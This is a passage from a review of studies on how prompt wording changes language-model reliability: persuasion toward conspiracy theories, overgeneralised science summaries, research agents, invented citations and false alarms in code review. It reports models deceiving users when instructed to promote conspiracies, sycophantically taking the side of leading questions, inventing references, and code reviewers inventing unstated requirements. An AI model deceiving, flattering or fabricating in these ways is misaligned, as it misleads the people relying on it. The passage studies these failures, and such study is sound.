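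The researchers argue that GPT-4o's deception was at least partly "volitional", because the model avoided many false claims once it was told not to lie. In other words, many of its errors were not due to ignorance. This explanation makes sense when the model had permission to invent evidence, but it is less clear for the information prompt, which never gave such permission. Telling a model to be truthful can't supply knowledge it lacks, which may be why the models in Lin and colleagues' election experiments made errors despite instructions to be truthful.

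Nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted either, because the researchers stepped in straight after the final rating. They told everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a conspiracy that it might have misled them, and a second chatbot then corrected it. Its prompt asked it to address every incorrect point thoroughly, with verifiable facts and as much detail as possible. Here a request for thoroughness clearly helped. In the first study, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended up lower than before the experiment. Belief also fell considerably in the truth-constraint study, where few of the original claims were false, so corrections can work on misleading impressions as well as false statements.

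### Which models will argue for a conspiracy?

The fourth study used newer models, which differed greatly in how often they would argue for the theories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 21.4% of cases, compared with 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 94% for xAI's Grok 4 and 97% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A truth constraint can change much less in a model that usually refuses. The results for GPT-4o may therefore be a poor guide to how much the same sentences would change another model's behaviour, even one from the same company.

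### Facts in support of a sound conclusion

Giving people many facts can also leave them better informed. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Its two experiments had 2,193 American participants who believed a conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it at about 81 out of 100 on average. In the main experiment, GPT-4 argued against the theory over three rounds, and the researchers changed one feature at a time.

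| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, points |
|---|---|
| Standard: persuade with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Tell participants that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under that ban, the chatbot turned to stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and made 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Across the conversations, belief fell more when the chatbot rebutted the person's reasons with evidence and cited sources. Building rapport and telling stories made no measurable difference. The prompt that banned evidence also prohibited critical thinking and alternative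 explanations, so the result shows the value of a reasoned case rather than of facts alone.

The chatbot could persuade people without a conversation. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 points for a full conversation and 1.4 points for a conversation about something unrelated.

The version with short replies helps separate the effect of evidence from the effect of flooding readers with claims. It halved the word count and reduced claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation, with no detectable loss of persuasion. At the 0.30 points per claim that Hackenburg and colleagues found, removing 8.5 claims should have reduced persuasion by about 2.5 points. The estimated change was instead a gain of 2.7 points, and its 95% interval excluded a loss larger than 1.5.

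This conflicts with the idea that more claims always persuade better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the total number of claims predicted persuasion even better than the number of accurate ones. The results may differ because participants in *Just the Facts* first explained why they believed the theory, so a short reply could address those reasons directly. Someone who thinks the rippling flag proves a hoax mainly needs to hear about the rod. Costello and colleagues likewise suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. They could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, and they didn't test what happens when a chatbot gives more facts than usual.

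Warning people had less effect here than in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, where showing users the chatbot's instructions halved its influence. Participants in *Just the Facts* learned only that the AI would try to change their minds, not how it would do so or that it had instructions to hide this aim. But a good case against a false belief may also keep more of its influence after disclosure than a one-sided case for a policy.

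The instruction to inform is the closest of these to an ordinary epistemic instruction. GPT-4 had to give "accurate information about the state of the evidence", including the key claims, why each was true or false, and what this meant for the theory as a whole. Unlike the chatbots told to promote conspiracies truthfully, it wasn't assigned a conclusion. The prompt did call the belief a conspiracy theory, which may have suggested the answer, and the researchers sorted the model's claims by type rather than scoring their accuracy. But the instruction to inform worked as well as the instruction to persuade, so a chatbot can correct a false belief without being assigned a side.

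## Prompt comparisons: asking for accurate summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that models were more likely to overstate the scope of a study's findings when the prompt told them not to introduce inaccuracies. One would expect such an instruction to be safest when summarising a paper, because the text to match is in the prompt and the model, unlike the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, isn't arguing for a position.

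The researchers collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts, the short overviews at the top of research papers, and 600 were of full medical articles. There were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

The simple prompt was only a request for a summary. The step-by-step prompt added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", because that phrase had produced the most accurate answers in an earlier study. The accuracy prompt included the line "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The study is therefore a paired-prompt test on a neutral task.

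### Three signs that a summary goes too far

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of wording in each text's conclusions. One is the generic statement, which describes a whole category of people or things without specifying how many of them it covers. For example, where researchers reported in one abstract that disinformation had harmed "participants' climate change beliefs", ChatGPT wrote that it "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change".

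Another sign is a shift from past to present tense. Changing "patients improved" to "patients improve" suggests that the result holds for people outside the trial. For example, a finding that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats became a statement that it "does not significantly increase" them.

The last changes description into advice. Researchers wrote that their results supported using the Mediterranean diet in people who already had heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" for these patients.

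Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text as having a generalised conclusion if it contained at least one of these. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it had a generalised conclusion and the original did not. They didn't judge whether the broader claim was true, or whether the original researchers had been too bold.

Two researchers classified the texts. A third, who didn't know where each text came from, reclassified 100 of them, and agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper describes only the third researcher as blind to the source, but verb tenses are fairly hard to misclassify to fit a hoped-for result. The result was also the opposite of what one would expect from asking for accuracy.

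### More generalised conclusions, except from Claude

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts did.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
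| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

DeepSeek changed the most. Of the 80 abstracts without a generalised conclusion, its summaries introduced one for 29 under the simple prompt and 67 under the accuracy prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, introducing one for 14 abstracts under the simple prompt and 8 under the accuracy prompt.

Across all the summaries of abstracts, the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The odds are the share of summaries with such a conclusion divided by the share without one, so doubling the odds doesn't double the number of summaries. If half of a model's summaries had a generalised conclusion under the simple prompt, the odds would be 1, and the accuracy prompt would give

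new odds = 1 × 1.90 = 1.90

new share = 1.90 / (1 + 1.90) ≈ 66%.

The two ends of the interval would give 53% and 77%, so the effect could be anything from slight to very large. The p-value was 0.020, just under the study's significance threshold of 0.025. A second analysis, which allowed the effect to differ between models, gave much stronger evidence that the choice of prompt mattered (p < 0.001).

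The average also depends heavily on one model. Adding up the table gives 71 more generalised summaries with the accuracy prompt than with the simple prompt, and 41 of those came from DeepSeek. Without DeepSeek, the share of summaries that were generalised rises from 54% with the simple prompt to 60% with the accuracy prompt. Five of the six models generalised more often with the accuracy prompt, which is suggestive, but six models are too few to predict how another model would respond.

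The step-by-step prompt had no significant overall effect, but results differed widely between models. Generalised conclusions rose by 22 for DeepSeek and 10 for ChatGPT-4o, and fell by 13 for Llama 3.3. So for DeepSeek, a prompt that asked for careful work without mentioning inaccuracies produced about half the increase that the accuracy prompt did.

Both prompts may simply have led some models to write more. One generalised sentence anywhere in the conclusions is enough for a summary to count, so a longer summary has more chances to include one. Suppose that each sentence has a 10% chance of being too broad, independently of the others. Then

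6 sentences: 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% of summaries count as generalised

12 sentences: 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

Peters and Chin-Yee say their prompts requested "systematic, detailed, and faithful" summaries, and detailed summaries tend to be longer. Their statistical model adjusted for temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, but not for summary length. None of their prompts asked only for a longer summary.

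### Does a change of tense mislead anyone?

In the study's breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralised always equals the number that changed a finding from past to present tense, so the headline measure is in effect a count of tense changes for those models. On the full set of 200 abstracts, the accuracy prompt raised this count from 23 to 33 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 41 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo. The number of summaries that turned findings into generic statements stayed at 31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell from 51 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo. The number that turned findings into advice rose from 3 to 7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 5 to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo. The extra errors for these two models were therefore mostly tense changes. Peters and Chin-Yee give only totals for the newer models, including DeepSeek, so we can't tell whether the same is true of the largest increases.

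Some of the broader claims are clearly worse than others. Changing the tense of the coffee finding probably does very little harm. But Llama 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial's conclusion was that two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The model left out the doses and the duration, and added a claim of safety that the conclusion didn't make. The measure counts this summary and the coffee summary the same way.

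Checking whether a summary adds a generalised conclusion also works much better in medicine than elsewhere. Of the 200 abstracts in the full set, 108 already had generalised conclusions. Only 20 of these were medical, while 88 were among the 100 from general science journals, where summaries had hardly any room to add one. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) compares journals and reports that researchers' claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in formal sciences such as mathematics. A proved theorem stays true, so there is no need to report it in the past tense, and the accuracy prompt might have quite different effects on summaries of such work.

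Grawitch raises a more basic objection in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*. He argues that the study measures whether a summary keeps to the wording of a text, not whether it distorts the evidence, so even a reasonable inference counts as an error. Researchers write abstracts to be brief and defensible, then generalise much more freely in the discussion sections of the same papers. Readers want a summary to tell them what the findings mean, which may require some generalising.

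This is a good reason not to read the table as a count of misleading summaries. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between prompts, because both were used on the same abstracts, and a standard that is too strict would be too strict for both. Asking for no inaccuracies also gives the model a reason to stay closer to the original rather than interpret it more freely.

Expert writers can also summarise research without broadening its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 600 model summaries of 100 medical articles with expert-written summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to have generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Grawitch replies that the experts' summaries are another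 unusually cautious kind of writing. Summaries for newspapers or university press offices might well have looked more like the models'.

The disagreement partly depends on how readers interpret the wording. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate how widely 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each person saw some conclusions as generic statements, some in the past tense, and some with a hedge such as "the study suggests that". The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 separate chats each.

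Overall, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generic ones for how widely they applied, so the wording seems to matter, though not hugely. They scored slightly higher for credibility, so a writer who keeps the past tense needn't worry about losing readers' trust.

Psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted generic statements more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points. A scientist may write "statins reduce the risk" and assume readers will supply the limits, but many won't. The models' ratings were higher than laypeople's, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. Putting a claim in the past tense also lowered the models' ratings less than laypeople's. If a model hardly treats "reduced" as narrower than "reduces", an instruction to avoid inaccuracies may not lead it to preserve the tense. That could explain why the accuracy prompt didn't help,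 but not why it made most models worse.

Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report that a treatment had worked in a study. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its chats, and some of its answers called this wording confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did. It had been the worst affected by the accuracy prompt in the earlier study, so a model's stated preference may be a poor guide to how it writes summaries, though the two studies used different versions of DeepSeek.

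### The ironic rebound hypothesis

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have backfired because of how it was phrased. People who try not to think of a pink elephant often think of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. The usual explanation is that people have to keep checking for the forbidden thought, which keeps it in mind. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies might similarly make it more likely to produce them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this, and they warn against treating models too much like people.

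*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested whether banning a word makes a model more likely to use it. The researchers gave nine open models 5,000 prompts that named a topic, banned a particular word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of other text. They measured how probable the banned word was as the next word. For most models, it was more probable soon after the ban than after a lot of other text. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, for which this difference was small or even reversed.

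*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) provides limited support for the hypothesis. A ban on the word "Eiffel" contains that word, and language models tend to repeat words they have just read. To separate the effect of the ban from that of the mention, Ramnauth and Scassellati compared prompts that banned a concept, asked for it, or left it out. They trained simple classifiers to detect the concept in the internal activity of three small models. The signal was strongest when the prompt asked for the concept, weaker when the prompt banned it, and much weaker when the prompt left it out.

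So the banned concept remained active inside the models, but less than when the prompt asked for it. Llama 3.1 8B named the concept in 10% of its answers when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt banned it. Answers were still slightly closer in meaning to the concept when the prompt banned it than when the prompt didn't mention it. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that their results don't consistently support the strong form of the white bear effect.

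Applying any of this to summaries requires a further inference, because inaccuracy is a relation between a summary and its source, not a word like "Eiffel" that a model can use or avoid. The accuracy prompt didn't mention generalisation or verb tense, so it is unclear why a rebound would affect those in particular. If the prompt made inaccuracies in general more likely, wrong doses and misreported results should also have increased, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't count these.

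The results in the table also fit the rebound hypothesis badly. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all produced more generalised conclusions under the step-by-step prompt, which bans nothing, and Claude produced fewer under the ban. Rebound could still partly explain the results for some models, as could training that rewards confident answers.

A simple experiment could test whether the ban itself causes the harm. If it does, a positive instruction such as "keep every claim as narrow as it is in the original" should avoid the harm. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) makes a similar argument about a task in which a model has the answer to a problem and must write reasoning that leads to it. Telling the model not to reveal the answer seems to tie its reasoning more closely to that answer, while giving it a structure to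 follow weakens the tie. But the positive instruction about narrow claims is also more specific than "do not introduce any inaccuracies", so the experiment would also need a specific ban, such as "do not make any claim broader than in the original".

### Newer models and other tests of summaries

Searches of preprints, PubMed and the web in December 2026 found no replication of the accuracy-prompt result. Peters and Chin-Yee reran some models with the same inputs and got similar rates of generalised conclusions, so the tendency to overgeneralise seems stable for the models they tested. Those reruns did not test whether the difference between prompts holds for new wordings, texts or models. All ten models in their study date from early 2025 or earlier.

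Grawitch tried the three prompts on the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalisation didn't reliably appear. He calls this an anecdotal check, and a single paper about overgeneralisation is an odd test, since its subject may make a model less likely to overgeneralise. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared ways of prompting GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 to summarise medical guidance on knee rehabilitation, and found no significant differences. A 300-word limit usefully kept the summaries to a similar length, but the researchers used a single set of guidance and generated each summary only once. A rise in overgeneralisation from 65 summaries in 100 to 80 would be very hard to detect with so few summaries.

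Newer models can still overstate medical evidence. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 "frequently inflated evidence strength". When asked whether surgery to fix the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms, the model acknowledged that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". The study tested question answering, and it doesn't show whether asking for accuracy would have made the answers better or worse.

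Changing a prompt can bring a summary closer to its source. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025), a pilot study, tested six open models on summarising eight abstracts about yeast under seven prompts. Repeating one or two sentences from the abstract at the end of the prompt increased the overlap in wording between summary and abstract. Sentences picked at random did better on average than those picked for their importance. Asking for "a concise abstract" rather than just "Summarise" made the summaries less similar in meaning to the original.

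None of the seven prompts asked for accuracy, so the pilot neither supports nor contradicts Peters and Chin-Yee. Its scores also couldn't detect most of the errors they studied. If a model changes "surgery was associated with a lower risk" to "surgery is associated with a lower risk", six of the seven words still match. A model could improve its score by copying more of the abstract and still add a sentence of unjustified advice.

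Human judges can do better if they check whether claims are too broad. For *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of summaries of machine-learning research, two annotators checked 223 statements that a model had written about the contributions of 50 papers. They rated 91.7% as fully supported by the paper and the rest as partly supported. Models can therefore summarise research quite faithfully, at least in a field where many contributions are methods or datasets and don't need to be generalised to patients. However, the annotators checked support rather than scope, so a claim that was slightly too broad could have passed as fully supported.

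Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception in Peters and Chin-Yee's own study, where the accuracy prompt brought the number of generalised conclusions in its summaries close to the 20 in the originals. The truth constraint that Costello and colleagues gave to GPT-4o also made its claims more accurate, but it replaced a prompt that allowed lying, and the fact-checkers were looking for false claims. Summarising an abstract poses a different problem, because nearly every sentence in a summary can be defensible on its own, and the model may never treat a missing dose or time limit as an inaccuracy.

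Peters and Chin-Yee recommend avoiding general requests for accuracy. They also recommend setting the temperature to 0, which cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7, and suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. That instruction would lower the score on their measure, but it might help readers much less. A model could follow it by writing that dulaglutide "was an effective and safe treatment" without mentioning the 26-week period.

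## Prompt comparisons and audits: asking for thoroughness and sources

A model summarising an abstract has the text it needs in the prompt. When someone asks for a sourced report, a list of references or every error in a program, the model has to find or remember the material itself, and there may be less of it than the request implies. In controlled comparisons, asking for references led to more invented ones, and asking models for explanations and fixes when they reviewed code led to more false alarms. The effect on research reports is harder to assess, because most studies of them are audits, which measure how often a product fails but not whether asking for thoroughness makes it fail more often.

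### How a research agent builds a report

A research agent is a program that uses language models to search the web over many steps and write a long report with links. It turns a question into search queries, reads some of the pages, takes notes, decides whether to search again, and combines its notes into the report. In larger systems, several models share this work under a lead model called the orchestrator.

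*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that the evidence an agent finds early changes its next queries, the documents it selects and when it stops. An agent researching the sleep supplement might find a favourable trial first, search for more about the dose in that trial, and stop before reaching the three trials that found no effect. Every citation in its report could be accurate, but the reader would still see an unrepresentative sample of the evidence.

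Models also introduce errors when they pass notes to each other and shorten them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors to individual agents in such systems and found that most agents made many, except those that summarised a single document. In the two systems with stronger models, the orchestrator's main problem was citation errors, while the agents feeding it were more likely to make unsupported claims. The system with a smaller model made unsupported claims at every stage.

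Asking for full coverage can also add weak claims. If the plan for the supplement report includes a section on doses for young adults, the agent has to write something there, even though nobody has run a trial of doses in that group. It might fill the gap with a sentence from a seller's website.

Length by itself seems to lower accuracy a little. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) varied the length that a prompt requested for biographies. The share of accurate facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the length, the longer biography has

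5 × 9.5 / 5.5 ≈ 8.6 times as many inaccurate facts

5 × 90.5 / 94.5 ≈ 4.8 times as many accurate ones.

### Audits of research agents

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and research products in August 2025. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 of the questions, and the other 168 were about contested issues. The researchers split each answer into statements and had GPT-5 judge which of the listed sources supported each statement.

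The table gives the results for five research agents and, for comparison, GPT-5 with ordinary web search. The last two columns cover only the contested questions.

| Product | Statements per answer | Relevant statements with no supporting source | Citations that support their statement | One-sided answers | One-sided and very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, web search | 34.9 | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% | 16.4% |
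| GPT-5, deep research | 141.6 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| YouChat, deep research | 52.7 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Gemini, deep research | 23.9 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 36.7 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 30.1 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% | 5.6% |

Some of these numbers are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports averaged about three accurate citations each but fewer than one relevant statement with any support, which would mean that nearly all its accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements. Gemini's citation accuracy is 40% in the paper's text but ten points higher in the table. GPT-5's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with human judgements, at 0.62. The researchers also excluded the roughly 15% of pages they couldn't open, so a statement that relied on one of those pages may have counted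 as unsupported.

The audit did not vary any instruction. Its closest comparison is between a product's ordinary search and its deep research mode, which differ in much more than the request for thoroughness. For GPT-5, deep research did better on every measure in the table. Multiplying the averages gives about 6 relevant statements with support and 8 without in a search answer, compared with about 108 with support and 15 without in a deep research report. A much larger share of the report's statements is therefore supported, but it still contains nearly twice as many unsupported ones. YouChat and Perplexity, however, did much worse in deep research mode than in ordinary search, where between 23% and 47% of their statements lacked support.

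Deep research seems to have made Perplexity's answers sound less confident. In ordinary search, it used very confident language in over 90% of its answers to contested questions, and over 83% of those answers were one-sided.

One-sided answers remained common in every product, even though an answer needed only one statement on each side to avoid being labeled one-sided. But the questions were leading ones, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues gave GPT-5's research agent opposite versions of a question, each report took the side its question suggested. This looks more like sycophancy than an effect of asking for a thorough report. Asking the same questions in neutral form would show how much of the one-sidedness remains.

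It is easier to check whether a link works than whether the page supports the claim. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether links in AI answers worked. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never saved a copy. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of links were invented, depending on the model. Some of these links may have led to real pages that the archive missed.

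Together, two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. That difference comes entirely from Google's agent, which gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them. The same Google model with ordinary search invented 4.8%. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question and invented only 3.5%, so a long list of links isn't necessarily unreliable. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its agent to links it has visited, but they don't have access to the inner workings of either system.

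### Asking for references

The effect of an instruction is much clearer for references, because *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) changed only the prompt. Twelve open models without web search answered 900 questions about American court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third about obscure ones, and a third about works that don't exist.

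The neutral prompt contained only the question. Another asked for at least two academic citations. A third didn't mention sources but asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs, to test whether length alone led to invented citations. The table shows how many answers from the nine models trained to follow instructions contained at least one invented citation.

| Prompt | Preregistered scoring | Corrected scoring |
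|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.8% | 34.3% |
| Thorough, several paragraphs | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| At least two citations | 57.3% | 73.8% |

The two columns differ because the preregistered method counted as real any citation that a database search had matched. Naboulsi found that some of these citations were invented and rechecked the doubtful matches. In both columns, asking for thoroughness raised the rate, and asking for citations raised it more.

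These rates don't represent everyday use, because the questions were chosen to be difficult and the models have 8 to 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The study also recorded no cases of a model citing a real work for a claim the work doesn't support. *DeepTRACE* found that such citations were common, so Naboulsi's scoring probably missed them.

Part of the increase is because answers with more citations, like longer summaries, have more chances to contain an error. When Naboulsi added three more models and controlled for the number of citations, the estimated effect shrank considerably but did not disappear. So the request seems to have led models to give more citations and somewhat worse ones.

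In the three original base models, which were trained only to predict text, the rate of answers with invented citations instead fell, from 9.0% under the neutral prompt to 0.8% when the prompt asked for citations. Base models rarely cite anything and often ignore instructions, so this drop is not a sign of greater honesty. In a fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, the rate rose from 48% to 72%.

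When the prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 32% of answers from the twelve models included a citation, compared with 68% under the neutral prompt. Such an instruction will also remove some real references, which may be acceptable in a legal brief.

In Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten commercial models without search produced no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for references. When asked for references on the same topics, they invented between 11.4% and 56.8% of the ones they gave. The models in this test therefore invented references only when asked for them, but their answers without references may have contained just as many false claims. Neither Naser nor Naboulsi measured whether asking for references made the rest of the answer more accurate.

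The best and worst models in Naser's study found almost the same number of real works. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references, of which 3,149 were real. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 6,834, of which 2,949 were real. They differed mainly because Haiku invented thousands more references. Its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, invented a smaller share, 48.8%, so a newer model isn't always safer. For earlier models, Naser cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

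This suggests that models invent references when they run out of real ones, but the evidence is mixed. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 computer-science references at a time. Neither the size of the request nor turning on web search had a consistent effect. The models invented between 14% and 95% of their references. GPT-5 invented 51%, far more than a smaller model from the same family did in Naser's study. Rates like these depend so heavily on the topic and the prompt that a single figure for a model means very little.

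The kind of requirement in a request may matter more than the number of references it asks for. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models without search the same 144 questions with different added requirements. The table shows the share of references that their automatic check could confirm as real.

| Model | Five references | Five references from a given period | Eight references, organised as a survey |
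|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

Because all the periods ended in 2025, the models had to cite recent papers, which their training data covers least. At most 2.7% of references fell outside the period, so a developer who checked only the dates would have thought the instruction had worked. Naser found the same difficulty with recent work. All ten models invented a larger share of references when asked for "recent and influential" ones than when asked for "seminal and foundational" ones.

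The survey request, for more references grouped into three or four approaches, was an exception because it improved Claude Sonnet's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Claude could recall enough real papers to fill the longer list. Qwen couldn't, and the same request made its references worse. The change for GPT-4o could be due to chance. Asking for breadth can therefore help a model that can recall more good material, at least when the request doesn't also set a narrow condition such as a date.

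### Checking references against a record

Searching the web doesn't guarantee a correct reference, even for a paper the user has already named. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search turned on. The models received each paper's title and authors and had to write full reference entries for 931 papers. They got 83.6% of individual details right, including years and journals, but only 50.9% of entries had no errors. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, so the models still seemed to rely on memory when they could have looked the details up.

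In a second step, each model received the paper's official record and revised the entry. The share of entries without errors rose to 78.3%.

Rao and colleagues had similar success with links. They gave models a tool that reports whether a link works and whether the Wayback Machine has a copy, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. The tool left up to a fifth of the links unclassified, mostly because websites blocked it. It also fixes only the simplest problem, since a working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim.

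Asking a model whether a reference is real works badly. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references one at a time, half of them valid, with web search turned on. On average, the models recognised only 15 of the 50 valid references and 23 of the 50 invalid ones, which is worse than random guessing. Baidu's ERNIE identified all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the valid ones. The invalid references were probably harder than average to spot, because they came from published papers whose reviewers had missed them, but that doesn't explain why the models rejected so many valid ones.

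Comparing answers from several models can also help. Naser found that when at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Relying on such agreement would favour famous papers, so a literature review built this way might leave out an obscure trial that found no effect.

### False alarms in code review

A model reviewing correct code can only agree that it is correct or invent a fault. In Jin and Chen's study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models judged whether short programs met a written requirement, and they rejected many that did. Some added unstated requirements. Others reported errors that would never occur when the program ran, or rejected a working program for being slow. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) had already suggested that detailed prompts lead models to find fault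 too often.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. One prompt asked only for a verdict, and another also asked for an explanation and a fix. The table shows how often the models rejected programs labelled correct.

| Study and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
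|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, labels corrected after investigation | 3.7% | 5.9% |

In every row, the longer request raised the rate of false alarms by between about a third and three-fifths. The rate itself also depended on the models and the labels. With the same labels, the newer models gave about a third as many false alarms as the older ones, and most of the newer models' false alarms were due to mistakes in the labels. One benchmark's published code defined tests but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed. Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had passed the stronger tests. The models had often been right to reject these programs. In 29 of 39 cases confirmed by one check, a reviewer had named the actual defect.

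This is a serious problem for measuring false alarms, because a careful reviewer may find real faults that the people who wrote the answer key missed, and these will be counted as false alarms. Farrag concentrated on programs that the models had rejected, which tends to lower the measured rate of false alarms, so the corrected figures are a check on the main results rather than a replacement for them.

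Whether an increase from 3.7% to 5.9% matters depends on how much of the code is faulty. Reviewers rejected about 99% of faulty programs under either prompt. If 10 programs in 100 are faulty, then

verdict only: 90 × 0.037 ≈ 3.3 false alarms

verdict, explanation and fix: 90 × 0.059 ≈ 5.3 false alarms,

alongside about 10 real faults. If only 1 program in 100 is faulty, the longer prompt still produces nearly 6 false alarms for that one real fault, and about 85% of the reviewer's warnings are wrong. The cleaner the material, the less a warning means.

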